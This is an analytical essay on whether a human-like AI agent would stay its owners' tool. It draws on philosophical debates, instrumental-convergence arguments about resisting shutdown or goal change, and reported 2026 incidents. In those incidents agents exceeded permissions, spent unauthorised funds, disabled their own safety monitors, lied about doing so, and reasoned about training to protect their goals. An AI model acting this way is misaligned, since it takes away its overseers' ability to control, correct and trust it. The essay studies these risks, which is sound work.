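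A financier who plans a secret bid on a rented computer has to trust the computer's owner not to learn from the plan, but a hybrid that owned its computer could plan the bid without trusting anyone else.

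## Whether the hybrid would remain a tool

This report has so far treated the hybrid as a bidder competing with the financier, but people would presumably build it to work for them. If its owners set all its goals, it would be a tool, and any advantage it had would be theirs. The financier could respond to a rival's hybrid by renting one too.

Sceptics of AI catastrophe regard computers as tools because computers don't want anything. That reason doesn't obviously apply to the hybrid, since its engineers gave it desires.

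### Real desires or none

In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Searle granted that behaviour is all that matters if a computer only has to fly aircraft or win at chess. But he argued that anyone who fears a malicious machine must suppose that its malice is real, and that a machine without consciousness can have no real malice. Levine writes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that, on this view, computers endanger people only when other people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

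Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argued, much as Chalmers did, that the danger lies in what machines do. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thinks the cars are malicious. Hibbard also described two faults, both known as wireheading, that can occur without malice. A machine may delude itself about what it observes, or it may alter whatever approves of its actions, which could be a person. For example, a program whose score depended on the financier's satisfaction might learn to send flattering reports.

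The dispute hardly matters for the hybrid, which has the desires that Searle says computers lack and so could be really malicious even on his view.

Anyone who expects the hybrid to stay a tool must therefore say whether its intentional faculty supplies real desires. If it does, the hybrid has ends of its own. If it doesn't, it is hard to see what makes the faculty human-like, since wanting and planning are much of what the sceptics said computers lacked. Hankins's view rules out a middle position, because it holds that something either is an agent or isn't. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, describes a similar choice for advanced AI in general, between a tool that carries its programmers' values and a truly autonomous system that would have its own. Programmers could pass their values on to an autonomous system only in the limited ways that parents influence children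 or masters influence animals.

A sheepdog has desires but is still useful to a farmer, because breeders chose dogs that like herding and the farmer controls the food. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI quotes, thought that people would be spectacularly lucky to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and that robots using it would be useful tools. He may be right about lizard-like AI, but a farmer manages a dog partly by being cleverer than it is, and nobody could count on being cleverer than a hybrid with a human-like mind and a very large computer.

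Engineers might instead build a faculty that understands goals fully but adopts only the ones people give it. An interpreter can convey a client's threats accurately without wanting to threaten anyone. But interpreters have their own reasons for doing this, such as the fee, and they can resign. If the hybrid has no such reasons, something else must make it act on the goals it understands.

That could be an ordinary program with an instruction to buy the shipping company. It would consult the faculty about what the founder's family felt, much as Turing's machine consulted its oracle. On the sceptics' premise the program wouldn't really want the company, so this machine would be a computer with an unusually perceptive adviser. It might be very useful, but it would have little of the agency the hybrid was supposed to have. Alternatively, the faculty could have one real desire, to do whatever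 its users wanted. The hybrid would then have a goal of its own that happened to match theirs, and the financier wouldn't care about the difference as long as the match lasted.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether understanding alone can motivate action. Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act by themselves, whereas Kant thought that a better grasp of what is right brings a stronger motive to do it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, consider a machine that sees that its goals are wrong but has no motive to change course. They also ask whether a machine could have no motives at all, and whether it would then be a threat. Engineers could in principle build the obliging faculty if Hume is right. But if Kant is right, a hybrid that fully understood what the takeover would do to the ships' crews might refuse to continue.

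### Whether a creative machine can be obedient

In their dialogue with Walker, Pinker and Deutsch disagreed about whether a machine would keep the goals people gave it. Pinker followed Hume in treating a system's goals as separate from its ability to compute. He saw no reason a powerful computer should care whether it was a slave, unless someone had programmed it to. Deutsch expected machines with general intelligence to be people, and thought a slave revolt was the most plausible way for them to cause a disaster. He said, "If we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient," and he wouldn't call a machine general if it could never revolt.

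Deutsch imagined a machine built in 1900 to find a way of producing plentiful electricity. Nobody then would have guessed that the answer lay in the uranium atom. If the makers had restricted the machine to subjects that seemed relevant, it would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that the machine would need unrestricted knowledge, but asked why it would need unrestricted goals. A thermostat, he argued, just reduces the difference between the actual temperature and the one somebody has set. Deutsch answered that a thermostat isn't creative. He said a creative machine would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and would eventually get stuck unless it could change the values it used to choose.

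The example supports Pinker more than Deutsch. Steam and sunlight are different means to the same end, and an engineer can switch from one to the other and still want electricity. Deutsch's argument is stronger when a goal doesn't settle what to sacrifice for it. During the bid, the hybrid might have to decide whether to frighten a shareholder into selling or promise jobs that the company couldn't keep. The financier can't settle every such question beforehand. The hybrid could stop and ask, but asking about everything would take so much time that it would lose much of its lead over a person with a computer.

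Pinker concluded that people would do best to build tools rather than agents. Deutsch wanted people to bring up intelligent machines as members of society, which would mean no longer keeping the hybrid as a tool. He said that people are very good at bringing up children, since at most about one in 100 million becomes a serious danger. At that rate, there would be about 80 such people in the world. The method might work on a hybrid that was human-like enough to respond to an upbringing, but if engineers copied one that had turned out badly, there could soon be far more than 80 dangerous machines.

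### Reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown

A hybrid with no wish for freedom might still resist its owners. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that some aims are useful whatever a machine's other goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains this by distinguishing final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues to achieve something else. Staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving itself would help a machine achieve nearly any final goal. Müller and Cannon quote Stuart Russell's example of an AI that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and so has a reason to protect itself even if nobody programs it to.

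Suppose the hybrid's final goal is that the financier should own the shipping company. Halfway through the bid, the financier decides the price is too high and reaches for the off switch. Shutdown would leave the company unbought, so the hybrid has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to stop the financier from changing its goal. If it considers adopting a different goal, it has to judge the change by its current one, and by that standard changing is nearly always a mistake.

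A safer goal might be to do whatever the financier currently wants, because the hybrid would then have much less reason to resist an order to stop. But it would have a reason to make the financier easier to please, which is the second of the two faults Hibbard describes.

Goals that leave something out are also dangerous. Russell explained why in a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes: if a machine's goal covers only some of the things it can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes. A hybrid whose goal covered only the price and date of the purchase might drive the ships' crews to strike, because the goal didn't include their goodwill.

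According to these arguments, a machine would have reasons to seek power, but other reasons might outweigh them. Defying the financier would be risky, and a hybrid with a modest goal might gain little from it. The hybrid's desires are also human-like, and people rarely sacrifice everything else for a single goal. Still, people with very different ambitions nearly all want money and try to stay alive, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict.

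### Whether the hybrid could question its goals

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but its claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who works out how best to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

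Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Those who warn of existential risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't equally realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. To think of killing anyone, it would have to be able to think about the world beyond the board, and if it can do that, it might also drop its goal.

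Häggström replied that the program could consider whether other things were more important, but might conclude that they weren't. To a machine that cares only about Go, "better" means better for winning at Go. It could fully understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and still not care.

He allows some exceptions. Suppose a machine wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and a more powerful machine orders it to preserve ecosystems instead. If the first machine obeys, the stronger one will make 10¹⁷ paperclips, but if it refuses, the stronger one will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. The first machine would then give up its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

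Häggström thinks a machine could change its goal on moral grounds only if three disputed claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule this out. Even then, people might not be safe. If pleasure were all that mattered, for example, a machine might have moral reasons to replace human brains with something that could feel more of it.

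Häggström's reply seems right about a machine with one clear goal, but the hybrid may not have one. He says that people lack clear insight into what they ultimately want, so they try one aim after another and are easily influenced. The same would presumably be true of a machine with human-like intentionality. The hybrid might then question the goals its owners gave it, as people question what their parents taught them.

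Owners who want a tool would have a problem whether or not the hybrid questioned its goals. If it never did, it would hold on to a badly chosen goal. If it did, it might give up a bad goal, which would make it safer, but it might also decide that work its owners wanted done, such as buying shipping companies, was not worth doing.

### The pressure to let machines act alone

Owners could try to keep control by having the hybrid only answer questions, while people approved and carried out every action. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such arrangements would lose out to machines that act for themselves. One economic reason is that a firm whose machine doesn't wait for approval can outdo its rivals, as can a data-labelling firm that drops human supervision.

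Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a machine better at thinking. The methods that teach it to choose actions can also teach it which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. A machine that wasn't free to make these choices would give slower and worse advice, so the financier who insisted on a pure adviser might be less well advised than a rival who didn't.

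Hibbard expected something similar because he thought people who use very powerful machines to compete with one another would be careless about the dangers. Competition wouldn't remove supervision everywhere, because firms have a reason to keep human checks when the mistakes they prevent would cost more than the delay. But the financier may not know which checks are worth keeping until the hybrid has made an expensive mistake.

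Branwen uses "agent" to mean a system that acts without approval, which need not have goals of its own. A hybrid could conduct the whole bid unsupervised and still want only what the financier wanted, though the financier would have fewer chances to notice if it wanted something else.

### What AI agents have done

Companies already let AI agents do a lot without approval, and the agents don't always do what their users meant. By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misalignment, in which a model ignored instructions or did something its developers hadn't authorised and wouldn't have wanted. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June, and that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

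One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In their written reasoning, both models questioned whether they were acting properly before they went ahead. The second model reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

A person who wrote that would probably be making an excuse. A sceptic can reply that the model had learned from human writing what excuses look like, and that its training explains its conduct better than any desire for money. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, gave a similar explanation for the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. When a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to happen again. In the hospital case, too, an automated grader marked some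 of the model's answers correct and did not consistently flag how the model had got them.

Ambiguous instructions may have played a larger part in two cases from October. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes an agent that was instructed not to send messages on a workplace chat service. While repairing a testing system, it took this as permission to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation and was still investigating whether the models tend to evade monitoring.

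Misleading information can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A system misled in this way can do harm without having turned against its users, just as a soldier who fires live ammunition in what seems to be an exercise hasn't changed sides. But the explanation is disputed. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that such incidents resulted from the error and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim.

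It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious as the four. Those four cases amount to about one in 2.3 million of the transcripts reviewed, though many of the transcripts may have given Claude no opportunity to do anything similar. OpenAI is still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, so the 19 published cases may be only a small part of the total.

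None of these cases proves that an agent really wanted anything. But if the sceptics are right that the agents have no desires, a machine without desires can act against its users' wishes because of something as ordinary as a faulty score or an ambiguous instruction. A machine that lacks intentionality therefore won't necessarily behave as a tool.

The cases are much weaker evidence about what the hybrid would want. A hybrid with real understanding should see that an order not to send messages wasn't meant to silence a security alarm, so it might make fewer such mistakes than today's agents do. But people understand such orders too, and some still exploit the loopholes.

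Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that machines would protect their goals, and researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have seen something like this. While reading records of standard tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). It considered, for example, that if it misbehaved now, training might make similar misbehaviour more likely. The tests didn't mention training, and the researchers hadn't tried to produce this reasoning.

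GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that it keeps those goals and can pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, as the model tried to work out what would earn them. If so, a system can start to protect its goals without anyone having given it the ability to want things.

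Present-day models may have little power to act on such tendencies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal report.

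It is uncertain how long limited capability will keep the risk low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The hybrid would be unlikely to have the same limits, because it would combine a very large computer with a human-like ability to plan. Its owners would have to depend on safeguards or on the hybrid sharing their goals.
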